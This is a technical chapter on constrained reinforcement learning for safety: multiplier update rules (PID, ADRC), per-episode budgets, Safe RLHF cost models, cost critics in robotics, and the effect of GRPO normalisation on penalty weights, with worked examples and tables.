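$$\frac{dp}{dt}=4-\lambda,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(p-0.1)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}=-\eta\,(p-0.1)$$

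This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the share of wet trips swings around 0.1 and never settles. Each time $p$ comes down to 0.1, λ is at its peak, so $p$ keeps falling until λ has dropped back to 4. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag in the training curves of simulated robots.

In real problems, the curvature of the return and the cost usually damps the oscillations somewhat, but this damping may be weak. Convergence proofs avoid the oscillations by making λ change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that the policy may then break the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

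Their remedy comes from control engineering. A *PID controller* adjusts a setting, such as the power of a heater, using three quantities: the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Applied to the multiplier, with Δ for the cost minus the limit, the rule is

$$\lambda_k=\Big(K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\,(J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})_+\Big)_+,\qquad I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)_+$$

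The subscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and the three constants $K$, called gains, set the strength of each term. When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, only the running total remains, which is the plain update.

For the robot, the proportional term adds $K_P(p-0.1)$ to λ. The equation of motion becomes

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}=-K_P\frac{dp}{dt}-\eta\,(p-0.1)$$

The new term acts like friction, so the oscillations shrink and $p$ settles at 0.1. Stooke and colleagues derive the corresponding term for a general constrained problem.

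The table applies both rules to the same series of costs, with a limit of 25, $K_I$ = 0.01 and $K_P$ = 0.02. In real training, the two rules would also lead to different costs, because the costs depend on λ.

| Update | Cost | Cost minus limit | λ from the running total alone | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
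| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 15 | −10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 10 | −15 | 0.30 | 0 |

By the sixth update, the cost is far below the limit. The running total still applies more than half of its peak penalty, while the proportional term applies none.

The derivative term responds only to rising costs, and it can act before the policy breaks the limit. If the cost rises from 15 to 20, a gain of 0.02 adds 0.1 to λ even though the cost is still below the limit of 25. Costs measured from samples are noisy, so Stooke and colleagues smooth both the proportional and derivative terms.

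They tested the controller on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots incur a cost for touching hazards. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the plain update made the cost oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding the proportional term damped the swings. Raising $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but at $K_I$ = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes, and the robot's return fell because it rarely had a steady objective to learn from. In all four tasks they studied closely, the proportional term reduced total violations for every $K_I$ below 0.1, so the exact choice of gain mattered less.

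All these settings depend on the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the right λ is also 10 times larger, and λ takes longer to reach it if the step size is unchanged. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. With the correction, training curves were almost the same for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

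### Tightening the limit gradually

Early in training the cost is often far above the limit, and a controller set to close the whole gap at once is likely to overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an engineering method for systems whose behaviour is hard to model. The controller's target starts at the current cost and approaches the real limit smoothly. If the cost is initially steady at 50, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1 per update, the target is about 43 after ten updates and 30 after thirty.

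The method also estimates how much of the recent change in cost comes from something other than λ, such as noise or the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to cancel that part. The resulting formula contains the three PID terms, measured against the moving target, and includes PID as a special case.

When a simulated racing car had to reach a goal, PPO broke the limit during 80.9 per cent of training with the plain update, 72.3 per cent with PID and 47.1 per cent with ADRC. ADRC helped much less with DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, where the three figures were 71.4, 72.1 and 68.4 per cent. In an ablation with PPO, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, and removing the estimate of outside changes raised it to 54 per cent. A designer who wants only part of the method should probably start with the moving target, which is also easier to add.

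ADRC beat PID at every setting the paper reports, but its violation rate ranged from 20 to 70 per cent when one gain varied from 0.01 to 1. Although the paper describes ADRC as robust to its settings, the user has to choose this gain, and the choice still has a large effect.

### No update rule was best throughout

The widest comparison of multipliers suggests that the limit and gains can matter as much as the update rule. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark similar to Safety Gym. Four involve moving around hazards, and four involve running fast without exceeding a speed limit. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the best return available at each level of cost. Then they set two limits for each task and compared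 the fixed multiplier chosen from the map with the plain update and a PID controller. They ran each setting ten times, for a total of 2,480 runs.

The table shows the average return and cost at the end of training for some of the tasks.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier: return, cost | Plain update: return, cost | PID: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 10 | 5.80, 8.49 | 6.62, 9.06 | 22.34, 27.47 |
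| PointGoal | 25 | 23.80, 25.48 | 22.83, 25.52 | 24.73, 30.84 |
| PointPush | 25 | 4.96, 28.05 | 4.38, 25.35 | 5.49, 20.36 |
| HopperVelocity | 25 | 1,292, 6.31 | 1,683, 24.54 | 1,444, 26.56 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 400 | 4,089, 283.79 | 2,940, 315.36 | 3,366, 386.97 |

Of the methods that stayed within the limit, the plain update had the highest return in seven of the 16 combinations of task and limit, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. When the plain update exceeded a limit, it did so by less than 3 points. PID exceeded the limit more often, and in PointGoal with a limit of 10 its cost was nearly three times the limit.

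That failure was probably due more to the gains than to PID itself. Spoor and colleagues used a single setting, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and no derivative term. When the cost is 17.5 above the limit, the running total adds only 0.00175 to λ per update, so raising λ by 1 takes about 570 updates, a third of the run. The plain update, with a step size of 0.035, raises λ at least 20 times as fast in the same situation, even if the library applies it through Adam. PID's return and cost at the limit of 10 were close to the plain update's at a limit of 25, which is consistent with a controller that had barely begun to enforce the stricter limit. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that testing a wider range of gains would give a better picture.

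Their map also shows why one limit is not enough to judge a method. In a task where the robot circles an area, lowering the allowed cost reduces the return sharply below about 20 but hardly at all above that. They therefore recommend testing each method at one limit where the curve is steep and another where it is flat.

An average over runs can also hide failures. On PointButton with a limit of 25, PID's average cost was 24.85, but the standard deviation between runs was 8.39, so a good share of the runs must have exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If costs were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the average would have to be about 11 for 95 per cent of runs to finish below 25. Such a large margin may sacrifice a lot of return. Training several policies and releasing one that passes a fresh test could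 sacrifice less.

### A safe average can include dangerous episodes

Even a single policy that meets its limit exactly on average can exceed it in many episodes. With a limit of 25, a robot may incur a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half. A better multiplier does not fix this, because every rule described so far uses only the average cost.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, produced this effect with a simulated double pendulum, where doing the task well also tends to incur safety costs. They trained policies with a multiplier and, separately, with CPO, a method that enforces the average limit inside each policy update. Under both methods, the policies favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average safety cost met the limit, but some episodes looked like those of a policy with no safety training.

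Their own method gives each episode a safety budget and lets the policy observe how much is left. The budget starts at 1 and at each step falls by that step's cost divided by the limit. A robot that may cross water twice in a shift has 0.5 left after the first crossing and 0 after the second. If the budget becomes negative, a fixed penalty replaces the task reward for the rest of the episode. The method of Jiang and colleagues similarly tracks the cost so far in the episode.

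The policy needs the budget as an input to use it well. When Sootla and colleagues withheld it in the double-pendulum task, the policy became too cautious and left much of the budget unused.

On a simpler pendulum task, PPO, SAC and TRPO (a predecessor of PPO) stayed within the limit in every test episode when the budget was added. The multiplier versions of all three algorithms exceeded the limit in some episodes, as did CPO. In a Safety Gym task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget with the budget method, while violations were common with a multiplier and with CPO, which did better on the task on average. A PID multiplier made training steadier, but final results were similar to the plain update's.

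Sootla and colleagues describe the resulting policies as safe "with probability one". The method is designed to achieve this, but testing can't confirm it. They did five training runs and tested each policy for 100 episodes. Even 500 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 0.6 per cent. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

Another approach gives each situation its own multiplier, because using the same λ everywhere can make a policy too cautious in an empty corridor and too bold next to an obstacle. There are too many situations to list, so a neural network has to predict the multiplier for each one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single λ. Raising the multiplier at a hazard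 also raises it in safe places nearby, and when the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network can forget that it was dangerous.

Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which acts immediately while the multiplier catches up. It also trains the network towards an explicit target for each situation $x$:

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{0,\ \lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\}$$

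Here $F(x)$ is the predicted violation from that situation onwards, and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. With ρ = 2 and a current multiplier of 0.5, a predicted violation of 0.3 gives a target of 1.1, and a safety margin of 0.1 gives a target of 0.3.

ALaM had the best combination of return and cost across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Replacing the explicit targets with ordinary gradient ascent brought back some of the oscillation. ALaM's convergence proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the violation is convex, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. The experiments allowed a small tolerance of 0.1 because requiring zero predicted violation would have made the policies too cautious.

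### Safe RLHF

Language models have the same problem in a different form, since one policy answers many unrelated prompts. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every possible response.

Their method, Safe RLHF, starts with crowdworkers, who mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Asking separately made the workers more consistent. They agreed on 69.0 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 per cent of the safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

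The helpfulness comparisons train the reward model. The cost model $C$ also needs a meaningful zero, because a limit is useless on a scale that only ranks answers. Its loss for a pair of answers is therefore

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term puts the answers in the right order, and the other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. A harmful answer with a score of +2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label, while a score of −2 would add 2.13.

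The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(J_C-d)$$

This keeps λ positive, but how fast λ changes depends heavily on its current value. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.04 in their later rounds. If the average cost stayed 2 above the limit, λ would take about 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, and then only 11 more to pass 5. A multiplier that has become very small during a safe period therefore responds slowly to new violations, and one that is already large can grow out of control unless it is capped. Dai and colleagues feed this formula a moving average of recent costs, which reduces noise but adds some delay.

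They also split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost. In the combined objective, the penalty's weight is β/2 from the reward plus λβ/2 from the cost. Dividing the sum by 1 + λ leaves β/2, so the pull towards the reference policy stays the same as λ changes. If the penalty were only in the reward, that pull would weaken as λ rose.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, starting from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Each round used new answers, new labels and new reward and cost models. From the second round, researchers also wrote prompts designed to make the model misbehave and added the successful ones to the training set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human raters also judged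 the final model more helpful than the original, and its rating gain corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons between the two.

These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data and the adversarial prompts. A separate experiment compared the multiplier with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is reasonable evidence for the multiplier, although the experiment used one small model and only two weights between 0.5 and 5, the most promising range. It doesn't show that enforcing a limit requires a multiplier, since a fixed penalty on the excess produced more safe answers in the *Certifiable Safe RLHF* ablation.

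### When safe answers offset harmful ones

When costs can fall below zero, harmless answers can offset harmful ones in an average limit. If 90 answers out of 100 have a cost of −4 and ten have a cost of +6, the average is −3. This meets the limit from Dai and colleagues' later rounds, although a tenth of the answers are harmful. The model could also offset harmful answers by making harmless ones more cautious, for instance by refusing ordinary requests.

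The 2024 paper on Rectified Policy Optimization calls this *safety compensation*. Its method penalises violations prompt by prompt and gives no credit for costs below zero, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. In the example, the ten harmful answers produce an average violation of 0.6 however safe the other ninety are, and the policy can reduce that average only by making those ten less harmful.

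HC-RLHF, a 2025 method, addresses a different weakness: a measured average may be lower than the true one by chance. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes it as replacing the average constraint with a high-confidence guarantee, based on the *Seldonian* framework. Algorithms in that framework return a trained policy only if it passes a statistical safety test.

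In a simple version of such a test, a model passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence range for its average cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0, and 1,000 fresh answers have an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 2. The upper end is about +0.004, so the model fails, although its measured average is within the limit. With 2,000 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the upper end is about −0.03 and the model passes. The test gives more confidence in the average, but the model with ten harmful answers in a hundred could still pass it easily. RAD, a 2026 method by some of the same researchers, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

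A designer who cares about individual answers should therefore apply the statistical test to the share of harmful answers, or to the average of max(0, cost). Both measures depend on the cost model, which correctly classified about 86 per cent of answers as safe or unsafe in Dai and colleagues' work.

### Reading the training curves

Most of these failures produce a recognisable pattern in a log of the return, the average cost and λ at each update. OmniSafe records λ as `Metrics/LagrangeMultiplier`. The log should also include the distribution of costs over individual episodes or prompts, because the average can look acceptable even when a few of them are dangerous.

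| Pattern in the curves | Likely cause | What to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and λ rise and fall in waves, and λ peaks after the cost | λ accumulates past violations with too little damping | Add or raise the proportional term |
| λ jumps between extremes and the return is low | The step size or $K_I$ is too high | Lower it and keep the proportional term |
| Cost stays above the limit while λ rises slowly | The step size is too small for the scale of the reward | Raise it, or balance the reward and cost gradients |
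| Cost stays above the limit while λ is at its upper bound or keeps growing | The bound is too low, or the policy can't meet the limit | Train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable cost, then change the bound or the limit |
| Cost is far below the limit but λ falls slowly | Adam, a long moving average or earlier violations are delaying the response | Use plain ascent, a shorter average or a proportional term |
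| Cost overshoots once, early in training | The limit is too strict for an untrained policy | Tighten the limit gradually |
| Average cost is at the limit but some episodes or prompts are far above it | The limit applies only to the average | Use a budget per episode, or penalise each prompt's violation |

When λ is zero and the cost is below the limit, the limit isn't restricting the policy. This isn't a fault in the controller, but the run doesn't show whether the multiplier would work if the policy would otherwise exceed the limit. A short run with a lower limit will test that.

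According to the OmniSafe guide, a large initial λ or step size can lower the reward, and small ones can allow violations. It helps to change one setting at a time and to repeat each run with several random seeds, because a single lucky run can hide either problem.

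## Keeping safety costs separate: cost critics and normalisation

A critic trained to predict return with the penalty subtracted becomes inaccurate whenever an adaptive multiplier λ changes. Separate critics for reward and cost avoid this. GRPO has no critic but has a related problem, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the penalty weight completely.

### Why a single critic goes out of date

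At the hospital junction, when both corridors are equally likely to be chosen, the average return is 6 and the average cost is 0.5. When λ is 2, a critic trained on the reward minus λ times the cost should predict 6 − 2 × 0.5 = 5. If λ then rises to 6, the correct prediction falls to 3, but the critic still predicts 5.

A wet trip now returns 2 and a dry trip returns 4. Their advantages relative to the old prediction are −3 and −1, instead of −1 and +1. The average push on θ is still −0.5, because an error in the baseline cancels over the two turns. But each dry trip now pushes θ by +0.5, towards the water, so a small batch of mostly dry trips moves the policy the wrong way.

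The error does more harm in algorithms such as SAC, which adjust the policy to raise the critic's estimate for each action. At λ = 2, the critic's estimates are 6 for the wet corridor and 4 for the dry one. When λ rises to 6, the correct values become 2 and 4, but training keeps pushing the policy towards the wet corridor until the critic learns the new values.

With two critics, the reward critic values the wet corridor at 8 and the cost critic predicts a cost of 1. The combined value is 8 − λ, so changing λ changes it immediately. Like any critic, both still need updating as the policy changes.

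### Putting an outcome into the loss

A moisture sensor or a fall detector has no gradient, but a cost critic does. If the action is a continuous quantity such as wheel speed, the policy can minimise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[-Q_r(s,\pi_\theta(s)) + \lambda\,Q_c(s,\pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the two critics' estimates and $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the chosen action. The software differentiates both estimates with respect to the action and passes the result back to θ. Because $Q_c$ predicts future cost, this loss term can also discourage an action whose harm comes many steps later, which a penalty on the current action alone can't do. For a language model, whose tokens are discrete, a cost critic normally enters through the advantage instead.

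The drawback is that the critic's errors also affect what the policy learns. Suppose the robot picks a speed $v$ between 0 and 2 metres per second, the reward critic's estimate is $4v$, and the true probability of slipping is $v^2/4$. With λ = 8 and an accurate cost critic, the loss is $-4v + 2v^2$, which is lowest at $v = 1$, where the robot slips on a quarter of its trips. If the cost critic predicts only half the true risk, the loss becomes $-4v + v^2$, which is lowest at $v = 2$, where the robot slips on every trip.

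Doubling λ would correct this error, provided that training updates λ from recorded slips. If training instead uses the critic's predictions and the limit is one slip in two trips, the prediction exactly meets the limit and λ never rises. No value of λ can correct an error that affects only a few actions, and training will find those actions because their underestimated cost makes them look better than the rest.

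A common precaution is to train two cost critics and use the higher prediction, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues did in *Recovery RL* (2020). Code for reward critics usually takes the lower of two estimates, also out of caution, so a programmer who copies it unchanged for a cost critic will get the optimistic prediction.

### Safety critics in robotics

In 2020, three projects tested cost critics that predict the probability of a failure, such as a fall or a collision. Researchers often call these *safety critics*. If a failure ends the episode, the critic learns to match the target

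$$c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q_c(s',a')$$

where $c$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. The cost critic can have its own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, which a single combined critic doesn't allow. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9, an action that leads to certain failure 16 steps later has a predicted risk of only 0.19. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is too high, as Thananjeyan and colleagues found in navigation tasks, the predicted risk spreads so widely that the critic can hardly tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

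*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces the first method, SQRL. The robot first practises an easier task where failures are acceptable, and the critic learns from them. When the robot moves on to the real task, it rejects any action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If every sampled action is too risky, it takes the least risky one. The policy's loss also includes the critic's predicted risk, weighted by a multiplier, so the policy learns to propose safer actions.

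In a simulated walk between lava pits, SQRL fell in 1 per cent of attempts during learning. In another task, a four-legged robot had practised at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC. On the hardest task, turning a cube in a robotic hand, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC did the task better.

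With the threshold set to a maximum risk of 0.05, the robot walked the long way round the lava, and with 0.2 it went straight between the pits. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tested the same kind of critic on a simple control problem with a known answer. The critic identified most of the safe situations, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. SQRL's safety guarantee also assumes an exact critic and practice data that cover every situation and action in the new task, which no real project can count on.

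*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses underestimated risk more directly. Its training method raises the critic's risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. This makes the critic more cautious where the policy departs from that data. The estimates are conservative only on average, so the critic can still underestimate the risk of a particular action.

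Across simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and it did the tasks about as well or better. One baseline, which subtracted 10 from the reward for each failure, did worse, but a test of a single penalty size is little evidence of what a well-tuned reward penalty could do. Even with a limit of zero failures, the robots failed quite often early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

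### Recovery RL and the plain penalty

*Recovery RL* uses the critic to switch between two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward. When the critic predicts that the task policy's proposed action is too risky, a recovery policy trained to lower that risk takes over for the step. Both the critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded examples of failures, so they can help the robot avoid some dangers from the start of task learning.

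The experiments compared several ways of using the same critic:

| Method | Where the safety signal enters |
|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Subtracts a constant from the reward at each violation, with no cost critic |
| RCPO | Subtracts λ times the critic's prediction from the reward |
| Lagrangian relaxation | Adds λ times the critic's prediction to the policy's loss |
| SQRL | Adds the same loss term and rejects risky actions |
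| Recovery RL | Hands control to a second policy when the predicted risk is high |

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its number of successes divided by its number of violations, adding one to both. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and about 3 times as high on a real surgical robot steering around obstacles. The ratio can hide large differences, since a robot with one success and no violations scores 2, about the same as one with 100 successes and 49 violations. But the separate counts also support the result. Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated task and usually among the most successful.

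The researchers kept the plain reward penalty in the comparison because of "its surprising efficacy and simplicity". It had no critic and, unlike the other safety methods, no recorded failures to learn from. Its success depended on the penalty weight, which they tuned heavily for each task. They did the same for RCPO and the Lagrangian method, which were also sensitive to the choice. Each tuning run can cause the failures the penalty is supposed to prevent, which matters little in a simulator but could rule the method out on a real robot.

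In most tasks, Recovery RL's remaining violations happened when the recovery policy was already in control. The critic had detected the danger, but the robot could no longer avoid it. In those cases, a better recovery policy, an earlier switch to it or a call to a human supervisor would have helped more than a better critic.

The task policy never learns from the safety cost, so it may be unsafe without the critic and the recovery policy. An engineer therefore has to deploy all three together, whereas a policy trained with a penalty can run alone.

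### When GRPO cancels the penalty weight

Suppose a language model trained with GRPO writes four responses to the same prompt, each earning a reward of 1 if it completes the task and losing λ if it is unsafe. All four fail the task, and one is unsafe. The scores are −λ, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of −λ/4 and a standard deviation of 0.433λ. The unsafe response's advantage is

$$\frac{-\lambda+\lambda/4}{0.433\lambda}=-1.73$$

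and the other three each get +0.58. Since λ cancels, a penalty of 0.001 has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. (Some code divides by $n-1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which is PyTorch's default. The advantages are then −1.5 and +0.5, and λ still cancels.)

If all four responses are unsafe, each loses the same λ. Subtracting the mean removes it, so the penalty has no effect. If only one of the four completes the task, its advantage is +1.73, and the update makes that unsafe response more likely.

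Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the general rule. When training combines reward and cost before normalising, the weight that actually applies to the normalised cost is

$$\tilde\lambda=\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the costs in the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined scores. With λ = 0.1, the effective weight is 1 in the group where every response fails. In a group where two responses succeed and one of those two is unsafe, it is 0.09. The same setting is thus eleven times as strong for one prompt as for another.

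Their method, Constrained GRPO, normalises the reward and each cost separately and only then applies the weights:

$$A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\sum_k\lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}}$$

Bars mark group means, and $k$ indexes the costs. The weights sum to 1, and each $\lambda_k$ is an adaptive multiplier. The table keeps the reward's weight at 1 for simplicity and shows the advantage of each group's first response, which is always unsafe.

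| Group of four | Combined first, λ = 0.1 | Combined first, λ = 1 | Separate, λ = 0.1 | Separate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail, only the first is unsafe | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.17 | −1.73 |
| First two succeed, only the first is unsafe | 0.89 | −0.58 | 0.83 | −0.73 |
| Only the first succeeds, all are unsafe | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Separate normalisation restores the effect of λ in the first row but changes nothing in the last. In code, it takes two lines:

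```python
def advantages(reward, cost, lam, eps=1e-6):
    # one row per prompt, one column per response
    z = lambda x: (x - x.mean(1, keepdim=True)) / (
        x.std(1, keepdim=True, unbiased=False) + eps)
    return z(reward) - lam * z(cost)
```

However, the weight λ no longer has a fixed meaning in units of reward. In a group of 16 with one unsafe response, that response gets a penalty of 3.87λ. If half the group is unsafe, each unsafe response gets only λ. Graded costs need care because costs of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 normalise to almost the same values as costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Setting a minimum value for the denominator prevents trivial differences from becoming large penalties.

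### What separate normalisation changed in practice

Girgis and colleagues first tried both orders in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. When they combined reward and cost before normalising, even a fixed lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits, but the agent also reached its goal less often, and the designer could no longer control the trade-off. With separate normalisation, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose. When a multiplier enforced a limit of 1 per cent, the agent used most of that allowance.

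The main experiment trained a driving model with 3 billion parameters. The model scores zero on any scene with a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. Otherwise, its score depends on progress, comfort and similar measures. Stage 1 has 450 real scenes, and stage 2 has 5,462 synthetic scenes that start from a poor position or heading, so the car has to correct itself. The constrained methods had separate targets of 99 per cent of cases for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the correct direction.

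| Method | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Stage 1 scenes without an at-fault collision | Stage 1 progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, reward set to zero by any violation | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 0.944 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, separate critics | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 95.5% | 0.868 |
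| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 0.796 |

Separate normalisation beat combining first in both stages. The stage 2 gap of 0.080 is the stronger evidence, because stage 1 has few scenes and the results include no spread between training runs. In the training logs for combining first, the multiplier for the drivable-area limit rose almost to its maximum, but the policy never met the limit and kept improving its progress instead. Combining first made the penalty too weak here but too strong in the grid world, so a designer can't correct for it by always choosing a smaller or larger weight.

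Constrained GRPO had a higher overall score than PPO-Lagrangian in stage 1 and made more progress. But it caused collisions in 4.3 per cent of stage 1 scenes, compared with 1.4 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian, which uses separate critics. PPO-Lagrangian also had fewer collisions and the higher score in stage 2, so a designer concerned mainly with collisions would prefer it in both stages.

The reward that drops to zero at any violation did worse than no reinforcement learning. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. PPO, which has a critic, reached only 0.589 in stage 1 with the same reward, so the lack of a critic can't be the whole explanation.

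### GDPO and MO-GRPO

Two related methods also normalise before combining, but use fixed weights instead of limits. Girgis and colleagues describe MO-GRPO (2025) as a way to give objectives with different variances equal influence. In the driving test, a version of this approach with four equal weights scored 0.490 in stage 1, against 0.445 for combining before normalising. Hand-picked weights raised the score to 0.623. All three scores are below the untrained starting point's 0.651. Separate normalisation was therefore not enough without suitable weights, which the multipliers set during training.

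After summing the normalised rewards, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises the totals across the whole batch, which keeps updates a similar size however many rewards there are. Every group shares the same divisor, so this step doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt. Liu and colleagues report better results than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding.

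They also tested a simpler remedy, subtracting the group mean but skipping the division. In the group where all four responses fail, this gives the unsafe one an advantage of −0.75λ, so the size of the penalty depends on the weight again. But on their tool-use task, the model trained this way failed to learn the required output format. That result concerns formatting, but it is a reason to test the simpler remedy before relying on it for a safety penalty.

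Even with GDPO, a weight may not produce the intended priority if one objective is much easier than another, because the model tends to improve on the easier one. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest giving the easier reward only when the harder objective reaches a threshold. Girgis and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they trained language models on school mathematics, using short answers as the reward and correctness as a constraint. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens and 76.8 per cent were correct, while Constrained GRPO's averaged 257 tokens and 88.7 per cent were correct.

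### Groups in which every response is unsafe

Under all of these methods, a yes-or-no penalty has no effect when every response in the group is unsafe. Larger groups make this less likely, as long as the model sometimes gives a safe answer. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 90 per cent of the time, every response is unsafe in 66 per cent of groups of four, but in only 19 per cent of groups of sixteen.

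Giving the task reward only to safe responses stops the update from favouring an unsafe success. In the last row of the earlier table, the advantage would be 0 instead of +1.73. The model would then learn nothing from that group, which is also the weakness of the all-or-nothing driving reward.

A graded cost can provide a signal because it rates some unsafe responses as worse than others. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) penalises each attempt in proportion to how much worse its violation is, applying the penalty after normalisation so that the division can't rescale it. The task was to manage a hybrid vehicle's power for 3,605 steps and finish with the battery within 0.2 percentage points of 55 per cent charge. Late in training, 75.4 per cent of attempts met that condition, compared with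 27.4 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

The task is especially hard for a critic, which has to predict the result of one final check thousands of steps ahead. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because Rownak and colleagues ran their tuning experiments on one of the four random seeds they later averaged. The method also has several other parts, including an ordinary multiplier, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the added penalty alone.

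If only a yes-or-no cost is available, the designer can compare it with the batch average instead of the group average. Suppose 20 per cent of responses in the batch are unsafe and λ is 1. Each response in an all-unsafe group then loses 0.8. An unsafe success still has an advantage of 1.73 − 0.8 = +0.93, which becomes negative only if λ exceeds about 2.2. This version is noisier because some prompts provoke far more unsafe answers than others.

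### When a separate critic is worth its cost

A designer who already trains a critic and plans to adjust λ should nearly always predict cost separately. This can require little extra computation. For their PPO-Lagrangian driving model, Girgis and colleagues used one value network with a separate output layer for the reward and for each cost. Separate predictions are less useful with a fixed weight β because the combined target never changes, but they still make it easier to see why the policy prefers an action.

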